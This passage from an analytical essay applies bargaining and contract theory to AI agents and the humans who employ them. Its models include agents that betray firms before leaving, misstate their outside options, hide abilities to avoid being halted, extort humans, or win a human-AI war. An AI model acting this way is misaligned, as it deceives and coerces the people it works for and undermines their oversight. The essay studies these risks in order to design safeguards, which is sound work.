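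Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on humans: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. A logistics agent could leave its current firms long before either happened if other humans were willing to supply it.

### Why an agent might invest too much in leaving

An agent may want a better outside option even if it never intends to leave. If the firms raise its pay whenever it gets a better offer, it can gain by spending time looking for offers instead of doing their work.

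*Recursive Bargaining with Endogenous Threats* (Marimon and Rendahl 2009), a preliminary paper, models a partnership in which one partner divides its resources each period between joint production and outside activities that improve its future offers. When an offer beats that partner's current terms, the other partner matches it exactly, and the new terms last until a better offer arrives. The first partner therefore puts too much into outside activities. For example, an employee might look for rival job offers during working hours, or choose training that any employer would value over training useful only in the current job.

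Suppose the arrangement produces 20 per period and the agent gets half. Its outside option is 9, but it could raise that to 12 by spending a fifth of its time on other contacts for one period. Output in that period falls to 16 and the agent's half to 8, so it loses 2. The agent stays with the same firms, but from the next period on they have to give it 12 instead of 10. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, the raise is worth 8 today, which leaves the agent 6 better off. The firms lose 2 now and 2 in every later period, for a discounted total of 10. Together, the two sides lose 4.

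Marimon and Rendahl show that, under some simplifying assumptions, this waste stops after a finite time. Outside offers have an upper limit, so once a partner's share is large enough, no offer can beat it. In the example, if nobody else would ever pay more than 12, the agent would have no reason to keep searching. An AI agent that kept becoming more capable could raise that limit repeatedly, and each increase would give it a reason to search again.

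Matching the offer doesn't remove the temptation to betray either. Under the no-betrayal constraint, the firms must pay at least 16(1 − δ) + δv, which is 3.2 + 0.8v when δ is 0.8. When v is 12, the minimum is 12.8, so an agent paid 12 would have no reason to leave openly but would still gain by cheating before it left.

### Why an agent might misstate its outside option

If only the agent knows v, it can also gain by lying about it. Whether it gains by overstating or understating v depends on who has the bargaining power, as in Halac's model.

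Suppose the firms set the terms and want to pay the least that keeps the agent honest. With δ = 0.8, the formula above gives a payment of 4.8 if v is 2 and 8 if v is 6. An agent whose true outside option is 2 would therefore gain 3.2 per period, or a discounted total of 16, by convincing the firms that it was 6.

Now suppose the agent sets the terms. It asks for 10 per period, and the firms decide how much stock to trust it with. They are safe if the extra gain from stealing is at most four times the agent's later loss per period, 10 − v. That limit is 32 if v is 2, but only 4 if v is 9. An agent that convinced the firms its outside option was 2 when it was really 9 could gain an extra 32 by stealing and lose future income worth only 4.

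With these figures, the firms would lose more if an agent understated its outside option to gain access than if it exaggerated that option to raise its pay. An agent may also understate its abilities to avoid being halted.

The firms can't solve this by offering a choice of contracts and watching which one the agent picks. Halac shows that any contract that would signal strong commitment is even more attractive to a party that plans to break it. Outside options are revealed only when one type of party breaks a promise or rejects an offer. Even a rejection isn't always informative, since a patient party with a poor outside option may also refuse an offer to get better terms later.

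In Halac's model the hidden outside option never changes, so a long record of kept promises is some evidence that the option is low. An AI agent's outside option could rise with its next upgrade, and its earlier record would then be weaker evidence of how it would act after the upgrade.

### Tracking the outside option

The firms can estimate v by taking what other customers pay for similar agents and subtracting what it would cost to run this one. Repeating the estimate every quarter would show the trend. If the estimates were 2, 3 and 4.5 in successive quarters, the firms could expect 6.75 in the next quarter and about 10 in the one after. The limit is 8.5 when δ = 0.8, so they would have perhaps one quarter left to change the terms.

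The firms also need to know who controls each input in the table above, and how long the agent would take to replace it. Mohseni recommends monitoring both how capable AI is and how much of the labor, chips and power it needs still depends on humans. For a single agent, the list of inputs should include passwords, payment limits and customer contacts. The firms should separately record the most the agent could take before anyone noticed.

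Repeating the same trial with real money would show whether agents are coming closer to supporting themselves. The useful figure is sales per dollar of total cost, including computing. The seven models in Bottleneck Labs' trial earned nothing and the three in Andon Labs' trial earned 23 cents per dollar spent, but the starting budgets and rules differed, so the two results don't show a trend.

The most common mistake is to rely on test scores alone. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of $9,619. The same model brought in no new revenue from the real iPhone app. The app trial lasted only a day, but real customers were also harder to find. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index of general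 capability.

An agent's outside option, v, can also rise while its scores stay the same, for example if the operator gives it its own payment account and lets it deal with customers directly. The increase may be sudden, because an agent that has everything else it needs to earn money can earn almost nothing until it has a way to receive payment.

Agents may still have an outside option even though the businesses failed, because doing one job well for a new employer is easier than running a company alone. A logistics agent that could never manage a shop might still be worth 9 per period to a rival group of firms.

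## Whether any division of the gains can satisfy both sides

An arrangement can last only if some division of what it produces leaves each side better off than its alternative would. Economists call the set of such divisions the bargaining range. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with a war between humans and AI systems over a fixed stock of resources. The war would destroy 20 percent of the stock, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest, so fighting would get each side 40 percent on average. Both would do better under a peaceful deal that gave the AI systems between 40 and 60 percent. The range is 20 points wide because peace preserves the 20 percent that war would destroy.

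Changing each side's chance of winning a war shifts the range of divisions both would accept but doesn't narrow it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein calculates the value of war to each side by multiplying its chance of winning by the share of resources that would survive. If 80 percent would survive and the AI has a 70 percent chance of winning, the AI would accept no less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of the resources, and humans no less than 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent. That still leaves 20 percent to divide.

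The range of acceptable deals narrows when fighting would do less harm to either side. Suppose the AI could fight without harm to itself, while humans still expected to lose 10 points. At even odds, the AI would refuse anything below 50 percent, and humans would still accept 40. That halves the range by removing every deal that gave humans more than half. If the AI also became 95 percent certain to win, humans could get at most 5 percent. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to ignore the harm it would suffer from conflict. Its weapons would have to be cheap, leave the world's resources intact, and work too quickly for humans to destroy those resources themselves.

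Both sides must also roughly agree about who would win a war. If each thought it had a 65 percent chance, each would demand 52 percent, and no division could satisfy them. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between humans and AI, because test scores don't translate into odds of victory, no such war has ever happened, and each side can gain by bluffing. People who thought humans were certain to win would demand 80 percent, and any AI that gave itself more than a 25 percent chance would then prefer to fight.

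Bargaining can fail even when some divisions would satisfy both sides. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, two AI agents can commit to their demands in advance. If one commits to demanding 50 percent and the other 70, they reach no deal.

The logistics agent and its firms have a bargaining range too. Suppose they produce 20 per period together and the firms could make 8 without the agent, so the firms would pay it at most 12. If the agent's only alternative were to leave openly, some payment would suit both sides as long as v was below 12. But the firms also need the agent to be honest. With δ = 0.8, that takes a payment of at least 3.2 + 0.8v, as before. This minimum reaches 12 when v is 11. When v is between 11 and 12, both sides would still gain from an honest arrangement, but keeping the agent honest would take more than the 12 the firms are willing to pay.

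### Better than fighting or better than before

A deal can be better for humans than a war and still leave them worse off than they were before AI existed. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection is better off than if the gang burned down the shop, but worse off than if there were no gang. A party's disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails, including any harm the other side can then do to it. Its no-interaction baseline is what it would have had if the two sides had never met. Bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point. Mohseni asks when humans and AI can find terms that leave both above their no-interaction baselines.

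The model has one unit of resources, of which humans get a share x and the AI gets 1 − x. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how much people can do with their resources. The payoff rises with x, but each addition is worth less than the one before. Before AI, humans have everything (x = 1) and s is 1, so their baseline payoff, b, is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Once AI raises s, humans need only a share n = 1/s to match their old payoff, which is a quarter of the resources if s is 4 and a tenth if s is 10.

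On the AI's side, capability, κ, is how much the AI achieves toward its own goal with each unit of resources when humans support it. Humans can provide that support only if they get at least a certain share, which pays for their labor, institutions and infrastructure. Call it the upkeep share. With less than that, the AI is on its own and produces only the fraction θ, its independence. So the AI's output is

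κ(1 − x) if humans get at least the upkeep share, and

κθ(1 − x) if they get less.

The AI's no-interaction baseline is what it would produce with all the resources and no human help, which is κθ.

Suppose the AI cares only about its own goal. If humans get something, but less than the upkeep share, the AI produces κθ(1 − x). This is less than κθ, so it would do better without them. If humans get at least the upkeep share, the AI produces κ(1 − x), which is more than κθ only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans, meanwhile, are better off than before only if x is above n. Terms that put both sides above their baselines therefore exist only if

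θ < 1 − (the larger of n and the upkeep share).

If s is 4 and the upkeep share is below a quarter, exchange fails once θ reaches 0.75. If s is 10 and the upkeep share is below a tenth, it fails once θ reaches 0.9. The upkeep share can also set this threshold. If keeping human work going took 30 percent of all resources, exchange would fail once θ reached 0.7, even if people could match their old lives on a tenth of them.

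Suppose an AI has κ = 10 and θ = 0.6, and s = 4. Alone, the AI would produce 6. If humans get 30 percent of the resources, it produces 7 and the human payoff is about 0.70, above the human baseline of 0.63, so both sides gain. If θ rises to 0.8, the AI would produce 8 alone and won't give humans more than 20 percent. That share gives humans a payoff of 0.55, which is below their baseline.

Capability doesn't affect whether some division can satisfy both sides, because κ multiplies both what the AI gets from a deal and what it would get alone. Doubling all the logistics agent's payoffs made no difference for the same reason. A more capable AI endangers the exchange only if it also needs humans less, or if humans need a larger share.

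The model's simplifications could make exchange look harder or easier than it is. It treats human support as all or nothing, whereas in practice the AI's output would probably fall gradually as humans got less. It also assumes that both sides keep any deal they make, but as the logistics example showed, an agent that can cheat before it leaves needs better terms than one that can only leave.

Some evidence from biology supports the main result. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and they have survived inside far larger partners for a very long time. But Mohseni points out that the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential job. Domesticated animals differ in that they survive partly because people control their breeding. Humans could persist alongside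 AI in the same way, with the AI setting the terms.

### Threats as a substitute for being needed

Humans may still get a good share from an AI that doesn't need them if they can make conflict damaging to it. Suppose the AI would lose a fraction γ of what it could produce with all the resources and full human support if bargaining broke down. Mohseni shows that the AI will then accept any human share below 1 − θ + γ, provided the share also covers upkeep. With θ = 0.9 and n = 0.25, dependence alone would get humans at most 10 percent, but upkeep takes 25 percent, so γ must be at least 0.15.

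The AI's capability does matter when humans rely on these threats. Suppose humans could destroy 5 units of the AI's output, however capable it was. For a fully independent AI with κ = 10, that is half of what it can produce, so to avoid the loss it would give humans the quarter they need. At κ = 100, the same damage is only 5 percent of its output, so it would give them at most 5 percent. The threat stops being enough at κ = 20. To keep their share, humans would have to be able to do more damage as the AI became more capable.

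A deal that rests on threats alone doesn't leave both sides above their baselines. A fully independent AI that gives up a quarter of its resources to avoid losing half would still be better off if humans didn't exist. It therefore has a reason to find a defense against the threat, while an AI that needs human work has a reason to keep humans productive.

### Who gets the better end of the range

Even when some terms would be good for both sides, the parties may agree on others. Mohseni uses the standard bargaining formula, named after John Nash, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. Mohseni's version gives more weight to the side with more bargaining power, which might come from patience, speed or an ability to make firm commitments.

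An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives humans only what it must. Their share has to be at least the upkeep share if the AI wants their work, and at least what they would get if bargaining failed. Suppose s is 4, the upkeep share is 5 percent, and θ is only 0.2, so the AI would lose four-fifths of its output without humans. Any human share between 25 and 80 percent would put both sides above their baselines. But if humans would lose half their old payoff in a breakdown, they would do better to accept any share above about 9.5 percent. An AI that set the terms would offer barely more than that, and humans would end up far worse off than before AI, even though the AI depended on them heavily.

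Humans can therefore fall below their baseline long before the AI becomes independent. Mohseni traces a path on which the AI's capability, independence, bargaining power and capacity to harm humans in a conflict all rise. Humans drop below their baseline when θ is about 0.34, although terms good for both sides exist until θ reaches 0.67. Across 16,384 combinations of parameters, such terms existed in 62 percent, but bargaining led to them in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges that Mohseni chose, so they don't measure how likely either outcome is. Humans who foresaw the decline might try to halt the AI early, and the AI might hide its abilities to prevent that.

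Competition among AIs would help humans, up to a point. If several AIs want to work with the same people, they can outbid each other by offering a larger share of the resources. An AI that gets their help by giving them a share x produces κ(1 − x), and one without their help produces κθ, so each keeps bidding until x reaches 1 − θ. At θ = 0.5, humans get half the resources and, with s = 4, a payoff of 0.86. At θ = 0.9, they get 10 percent and their payoff is 0.33, about half of what it was before AI. More bidders wouldn't raise it, because no AI will offer more for human work than that work adds.

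The bidding also requires the AIs to compete with each other. Copies of one model, or different models run by one company, might bargain as a single party. People who can all supply the same work also compete, which pushes their share back down unless they control the supply jointly.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, human work adds nothing, and an AI that faces no threat will leave humans a good share only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this care as a weight α between 0 and 1. The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its own output plus α times the human payoff, so it cares only about its goal when α = 0 and only about humans when α = 1.

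If a fully independent AI leaves humans the share n, it gives up κn of its own output, and humans get b. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κn, which means that

α > κn/(κn + b).

Giving humans more than n doesn't lower the requirement, because what the AI gives up rises in proportion to the share while humans gain less from each addition. This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. An AI that sets the terms must care more about humans, because it raises their share only while it values the next small addition more in human hands than in its own. With s = 4, a small addition to a share of n is worth about 1.47 per unit of resources to humans, so α must exceed κ/(κ + 1.47). The table uses n = 0.25 and b = 0.63.

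| Capability κ | Minimum α under any bargain | Minimum α if the AI sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The required care rises with κ because a quarter of the resources becomes worth more to the AI, while its value to humans stays the same. The AI must give the human payoff about 0.4 times as much weight as its own output when κ is 1, 4 times as much when κ is 10, and 40 times as much when κ is 100.

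The exact values of α mean little, because they depend on the units for each side's payoff. If we counted the AI's output in units ten times as large, the figures for κ = 100 would become those for κ = 10, although the actual situation would be the same. The upward trend doesn't depend on the units, and it depends little on Nash's formula. Mohseni repeated some of the calculations with two other standard rules for dividing gains, and for AIs with θ above 0.8 the typical required α was about 0.97 under all three rules.

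The more an AI depends on human work, the less of the human share has to come from care. With θ = 0.8, human work is worth 20 percent of the resources to the AI. Humans need 25 percent, so care has to cover only the remaining 5 percentage points. At κ = 10, this lowers the minimum α from 0.80 to 0.44.

Developers train AI systems on things they can measure, such as approval ratings, so an AI may also end up caring about the measure instead of people's welfare. In Mohseni's model, imperfect tracking reduces the effective weight on humans in proportion. Suppose an AI gives its measure of human welfare 9 times as much weight as its own goal (α = 0.9), but the measure responds to only 40 percent of any change in actual welfare. The effective weight is then 3.6, which is below the 4 or so needed at κ = 10, although the full weight of 9 would have been enough.

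If the AI has no goals of its own and does what its owner wants, α measures how much the owner, a person or a company, cares about everyone else. The arithmetic is the same.

### How the AI's goal changes the price

In the table above, the AI values every unit of output equally, however much it already has. With other goals, the AI loses less by leaving resources to humans. The next table gives the minimum α under any bargain for four kinds of goal, again with θ = 1 and n = 0.25.

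| How the AI values its output | κ = 1 | κ = 10 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| By the square root of the amount | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| By the logarithm of 1 plus the amount | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| In proportion up to 5 units, then not at all | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

Since α depends on units, the trend along each row is more informative than a comparison between rows. With the square root, extra output is worth less the more the AI has, but the required care still climbs toward 1 as κ grows. The required care levels off at about 0.31 with the logarithm, which depends on proportional changes, so losing a quarter of its resources is about equally bad for the AI however much it has. Such an AI always gains from having more, so an open-ended goal doesn't by itself push the required care toward 1.

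If the AI wants only 5 units, humans benefit as its capability κ grows. At κ = 1 it can't reach its target even with all the resources, and anything humans use leaves it further short. At κ = 10 it needs only half the resources, and at κ = 100 only a twentieth. In both of these cases it can leave humans their quarter and still reach its target, so even the slightest care for them is enough for it to do so.

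In Mohseni's parameter search, the required α depended heavily on the goal. About 42 percent of the combinations required an α of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's output grew in proportion to κ, but none did when that value didn't grow with capability.

A bounded goal isn't completely safe, though. An AI that needs 5 percent of the resources to reach its target might take more as insurance against accidents or theft. The extra would benefit it only slightly, but if it didn't care about humans at all, that would be enough reason to take it.

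An AI that dislikes risk will also accept less to avoid a conflict. In the earlier example, war destroys 20 percent of the resources. At even odds, the AI has a half chance of getting the remaining 80 percent and a half chance of getting nothing. If it values resources by their square root, that gamble is worth the same to it as a certain 20 percent. It will therefore accept any share above 20 percent, while an AI indifferent to risk would want at least 40. The difference shrinks as victory becomes more certain. At a 90 percent chance of winning, the two thresholds are about 65 and 72 percent, and at 99 percent they are less than one point apart.

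An AI with a bounded goal may prefer peace even if it would almost certainly win a war. If 5 percent of the resources gives it everything it wants, a guaranteed 5 percent is better than a 99 percent chance of getting all of them. But the AI has to believe the guarantee. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that humans will take its share back, peace gives it only a 95 percent chance of reaching its goal, so it would prefer war.

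### If humans are cheap to keep

Some people expect humans to do well alongside AIs that don't care about them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it stole or fought, people might imprison it or switch it off, and it would make no more paperclips. But it could buy paperclips if the law let it own property and trade. Barnett thinks the vast majority of AIs with goals unlike ours would have no strong reason to harm anyone if they had those rights.

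In a comment on the essay, a reader answered that such an AI would make even more paperclips if it traded openly and also committed crimes it could get away with. Suppose a secret crime would double the AI's wealth, but there is a 40 percent chance that it gets caught and loses everything. On average it ends up with 1.2 times what it had, so an AI indifferent to risk would go ahead. Barnett had cited the argument, from research on war, that rational parties can usually find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. The reader replied that this bargain may be extortion, in which the AI demands that humans pay it to do no harm. Such a deal lies within the bargaining range but leaves humans below their no-interaction baseline.

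Barnett's case is strongest for AIs of about human ability, to which imprisonment or deactivation is a serious threat. That fits Mohseni's results, in which humans can get a good share as long as the damage they can do is large compared with what the AI can produce. The two disagree about what happens later. According to Mohseni, Barnett also argues that meeting people's needs takes so few resources that an AI with limited wants would gain almost nothing by hurting them. Mohseni accepts this for humans who want only goods and services, but points out that people may also want to be able to correct the AI.

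Even if goods are cheap, the AI can lose by accepting correction, because humans might use it to change the AI's goal. Suppose people put a weight of 0.3 on having control and 0.7 on consumption, and no amount of consumption would make up for losing control entirely. Suppose also that full control would give humans a 10 percent chance of overriding a goal that the AI could otherwise achieve completely. An AI that set the terms would then need an α of at least 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 to accept full human control. If the chance were 60 percent, it would need at least 0.67. The required α rises as oversight becomes more effective, but not as the AI becomes more capable.

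If θ is 1, an AI that doesn't care about humans and faces no threat gains by taking even the last 1 percent of the economy from them. The growth objection is that AI will make the economy so large that humans can live well on a tiny part of it, which in the model means a high s and a small n. That growth would reduce the share humans need, but it wouldn't give such an AI a reason to leave them that share.

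Growth reduces how much care is needed. If s rises as fast as κ, the share that humans need, n, falls as quickly as resources become more valuable to the AI. The minimum α then stays at 0.61, or 0.73 if the AI sets the terms, however capable the AI becomes. Mohseni replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those amounts only so far. If n cannot fall below 1 percent, the minimum α is 0.61 at κ = 100 but 0.94 at κ = 1,000.

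Humans could also have a smaller share without being worse off. In a later essay, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which humans lose much of their share of wealth and influence without violence. This would be a success for humans under Mohseni's test if their absolute payoff rose, even if their share fell from 100 to 30 percent.

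An AI that doesn't need humans might also leave them alone. If humans keep half of all resources without a deal and s is 4, their payoff is 0.86, well above the baseline. Mohseni agrees that humans need not be worse off in that case. They would be worse off if the AI took what they had, or outbid them for land, energy and materials, which could happen without violence.

If their agent leaves openly, the logistics firms are normally left alone, so they keep their warehouses and go on making 8 per period. Mohseni's AI baseline assumes that an AI on its own would have all the resources. That assumption fits an economy that AI systems have taken over much better than it fits a single agent leaving its employer. The firms can judge their agent by its outside option. The results on care matter if many agents together could take or buy up the resources people live on.

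### Will AI's appetite for resources keep growing?

The claim that an independent AI must be almost perfectly aligned with humans depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit compared with its value to humans. Mohseni assumes the premise but says it could be false.

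Part of the premise is easy to believe. More computing, energy and money would help with almost any goal that has no end point, such as finding prime numbers or earning profits. Businesses also have reason to want such goals in their agents, since a sales agent that stopped after five sales would be less useful than one that kept going. But the required care can level off even when a goal has no end point, as it does for the logarithmic goal in the table. The premise also requires that resources gain value faster for the AI than for humans. That depends partly on us, because an AI that made people's resources more productive as fast as its own would keep the ratio of the two values steady.

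The behavior of today's agents is weak evidence either way. The models that were idle for most of the Bottleneck Labs trial didn't seem to pursue money without limit, but they may have just run out of ideas. Many jobs that people give agents also have a natural end, such as delivering a certain set of orders. Even if most AIs have modest goals, that might not settle the matter, because those that keep more resources for themselves may spread faster.

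The logistics firms could check whether their own agent wants more computing as it becomes more capable. For one period, they could let it use as much as it liked, free of charge, and record how much it used and for what. If it stopped once the deliveries were planned, and a more capable version later stopped at about the same point, its wants would seem bounded. If each new version found uses for all the computing it could get, the firms should expect to have to offer more over time to keep the agent cooperating. An agent that knew about the test might use less than it wanted, so records of periods when it happened to have spare computing would be better evidence.

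## When AI agents can trade with one another instead of with humans

Human firms might refuse to hire a logistics agent that had cheated its last clients, but other AI agents might still trade with it. As more trade takes place among AIs, an agent loses less when humans shut it out, so its outside option, v, rises even if its abilities stay the same. The rise is smaller if AI traders shut it out too.

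### How a community punishes a cheat

In community enforcement, people punish a cheater by refusing to deal with it, even though it did not cheat them. This can keep trade honest even when the same two parties seldom meet. The best-known example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) might have an agent in Palermo sell his goods, and the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The economist Avner Greif argued that the merchants prevented this by hiring only members of their own group and never anyone who had cheated one of them.

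A boycott works only if merchants who lost nothing still have a reason to join it. In Greif's model, they join because a known cheat is more expensive to keep honest. Suppose the firms have a 20 percent chance of no longer needing the logistics agent after each period. An agent with a clean record then finds equally good work at once, while a known cheat gets only 2 per period. With δ = 0.8, paying a clean agent 4.8 per period is enough to keep it honest. A known cheat can expect to lose the job soon however well it behaves, so it has less to lose by cheating, and the firms would have to pay it about 7. Each firm therefore prefers a clean agent out of self-interest.

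Historians disagree about whether the Maghribi traders worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, examined the surviving letters and found merchants using formal partnerships, Jewish courts and Muslim judges. The authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Greif (2008) replied that such examples don't show that relations between merchants and agents depended on law, and that a quantitative analysis strengthens the case for reputation. The argument about pay doesn't depend on who is right, but the traders are weak evidence that a boycott can replace courts entirely.

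Edwards and Ogilvie point out that, even in theory, the boycott works only if the group is stable, its membership is clear, and news of cheating reaches every member quickly and accurately.

### What strangers need to know about each other

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) proved that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with the member's conduct. Cooperation is possible in theory even without labels if everyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too, because the cheating then spreads until it reaches the first cheat's future partners.

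This kind of punishment spreads slowly in a large population. The number of cheats at most doubles each round, so reaching 1,000 agents takes about 10 rounds and reaching a million takes about 20. With δ = 0.8, a loss 10 rounds away counts for about a tenth of its size, and a loss 20 rounds away for about a hundredth. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that cooperation of this kind can survive a small number of mistakes.

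Cooperation that depends on the threat that cheating will spread can't survive a small share of players who always cheat, according to Wolitzky's survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022). In a large population that already contains many such players, one more act of cheating hardly changes how anyone else behaves, so the threat deters nobody. Recognizing past partners doesn't help if any two players meet too rarely. Gossip does help, because partners who share their opinions of everyone else learn far more than either could alone. A market of AI agents would almost certainly contain some permanent cheats, since fraudsters can deploy agents too, so the honest agents would need shared records.

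People also have to report cheating honestly. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, buyers and sellers rated each other, and sellers often answered a bad rating with one of their own. A buyer who expected this had reason not to leave a bad rating. Wolitzky reports that eBay switched to rating only sellers in 2008. Human firms might likewise hesitate to report an agent that could damage their standing with other agents.

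The keeper of the records also needs a reason to be honest. Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, models a business that sells traders information about who has cheated, but could take a bribe to let a customer be cheated. Suppose honest trade brings each trader 10, cheating an honest partner brings 16, and traders without the service all cheat and get 2. A cheat gains 6 over honest trade, so would pay a bribe of up to 6. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, the business will refuse the bribe only if it earns at least 1.5 per period from the customer it would lose. But if it charges more than 6.5 per period, customers do better by cheating once and giving up the service. When traders can get more than 7 without the service, no fee satisfies both conditions. Good alternatives could therefore undermine a registry of AI agents as well as the arrangements it was meant to protect.

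### Why honesty is harder to sustain in a larger market

In *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, Dixit (2003) studies how self-enforcing honesty changes as a trading community grows. In the model, traders are spread around a circle and meet near neighbors more often than distant traders, but trade with distant partners brings larger gains. News of cheating is less likely to reach those far from the victim.

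In a small enough circle of traders, everyone is honest. At a critical size, each trader is only just willing to be honest with the person directly opposite. If the circle grows further, a trader can cheat someone far away on one side, and people far away on the other side may never hear about it. The trader also has more future partners to lose, but with plausible numbers the gap in information matters more, so the distance over which people trade honestly shrinks as the circle grows.

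Courts can enforce honest trade where gossip can't, but they are expensive, and only a large community gains enough from them to justify the cost. Medium-sized communities therefore do worst in Dixit's model, because they are too big to rely on gossip and don't gain enough from courts to make them worth paying for.

Physical distance hardly matters for AI agents, and a public registry could spread news of a betrayal to millions of them at once. But news may not travel as well from humans to AIs. If AI traders ignore the records that human firms keep, a firm betrayed by an agent can't warn that agent's next partners.

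### How a growing market undermines relationships

An agent that cheats can also leave for an anonymous market. *Reciprocal Exchange* (Kranton, 1996) compares such a market with a lasting relationship between two people who trade favors. Each person makes one kind of good and wants different goods at different times. Partners don't have to search for each other, but each can get only what the other makes. In the market, people can buy every good with money, but buyers and sellers have to find one another.

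Search gets easier as more people use the market. If a share μ of the population uses it and half of those users are buyers at any time, a buyer finds a seller in one round of search with probability 1 − e^(−μ/2). That is about 10 percent when a fifth of the population uses the market and 39 percent when everyone does.

The model's main condition concerns someone whose partner asks for a favor that costs c, at a time when the partner has nothing she wants. She will do the favor if

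δ²R − c ≥ δM(μ).

R is the value of the relationship from the next period on, and M(μ) is the value of trading in the market instead. The weight on a payoff half a period away is δ. On the left, δ is squared because the next payoff from the relationship comes a full period later, while someone who refuses can enter the market after half a period.

As the market grows, M(μ) rises and the largest favor that partners can count on shrinks, so relationships become less valuable and easier to abandon. Above a critical market size, partners may be unable to rely on each other for anything. Relationships can survive in a market of any size only if partners are patient and often want what the other makes.

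Suppose newcomers choose whichever way of trading did better in the previous round. If the market starts below the critical size, newcomers form relationships, and the market shrinks until nobody uses it. If it starts above that size, newcomers join the market until no relationships are left. Both outcomes are stable, so the population can get stuck in the worse one. In Cairo, for example, people use personal connections to get jobs and subsidized goods, which leaves less for anyone without connections and gives everyone more reason to build connections.

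Kranton uses the model to explain a change among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari desert. They shared meat from large kills and exchanged gifts such as knives, with long delays, so that one partner was always in debt to the other. Their huts faced the center of the village, where everyone could see what everyone else had. When the government of Botswana encouraged trade with them, they began to buy and hoard goods they had never had before, stopped facing their huts inward, and moved their hearths inside. The anthropologist John Yellen, whose account Kranton relies on, thought that easy access to goods was a major cause of the change. In the model's terms, the market weakened the punishment for not sharing and offered things that no partner could supply. We can't tell which effect mattered more from a single case that researchers interpreted afterward.

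Balmaceda (2024), in *Market and Non-Market Exchange and Market-Supporting Institutions*, is more optimistic about markets. In this model, people can use the market and keep their relationships. The market still draws some spending away from relationships, but people are better off overall. In impatient communities with middling incomes, improving the market's institutions increases informal exchange. That result is relevant to an agent that trades with both humans and AIs, but everyone in the model has the same access to the market. If AI agents had a market that humans couldn't use, the agents could gain while the humans lost.

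### When a human boycott stops working

To apply Kranton's reasoning to the logistics agent, suppose that its outside option after a betrayal is v = 2 + 10μ, where μ is now the share of AI agents' trade that is with other AIs. Suppose also that AI traders don't care how the agent treated humans. The table uses δ = 0.8.

| Share of trade among AIs | v | Loss per period after betrayal | Value of that loss today |
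|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 20% | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 40% | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 60% | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 70% | 9 | 1 | 4 |

The agent gains 6 by betraying the firms, so the threat of exclusion by humans no longer deters it once the share passes 65 percent. Above 80 percent, the agent would do better to leave than to stay, even if it didn't cheat first.

Each agent that leaves also makes the AI market more useful to the others. Suppose five equal groups of agents have discount factors of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and none yet trades with other AIs. The least patient group cooperates as long as v is at most 4, and the limits for the others are 6, 7.4, 8.5 and 9.3. If better payment software raises v from 2 to 3.9, nobody leaves. If it raises v to 4.1, the least patient group leaves. A fifth of trade then takes place among AIs, which raises v to 6.1, so the next group leaves too. That raises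 v to 8.1, and a third group leaves. V then reaches 10.1, which is above the limits of the last two groups, so they leave as well.

A slight improvement in the outside option has led every agent to leave the arrangement. Reversing that improvement wouldn't bring them back, because the thick AI market would still add 10 even with v back at 3.9 for an agent alone.

The result would be very different if AI traders shunned agents that had betrayed humans. At a share of 70 percent, an agent with a clean record could still earn 9 by leaving openly, but a known cheat would earn only 2. An agent that betrayed humans would then lose 8 per period, as much as it would without an AI market. AI traders would have a selfish reason to join the boycott if an agent that cheated humans was also likely to cheat them.

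### AI-to-AI commerce in 2026

Some of the software for an AI market already exists. In 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a standard that lets a program pay for a web service directly in digital dollars. The same year, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which lets users sign digital instructions stating what their agents may buy. Agents can also look up unfamiliar agents in the ERC-8004 registries before dealing with them.

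The number of payments agents make is a poor measure of trade among AIs, because an agent's payment may go to a business that people run, and one owner may control both the buyer and the seller. A better measure for the logistics firms would be how much their agent could still earn if every human supplier and customer cut it off.

For now, that amount is probably close to nothing, because people and companies still control the computers, bank accounts and access to courts that agents rely on. Companies also issue digital dollars and can freeze them. If every human refused to deal with an agent, it would lose its computing and its money, no matter how many AIs would still trade with it. So a high share of trade among AIs would raise v as the table assumes only if AIs could also provide one another with computing, power and repairs without human permission.

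### Would AIs protect human property?

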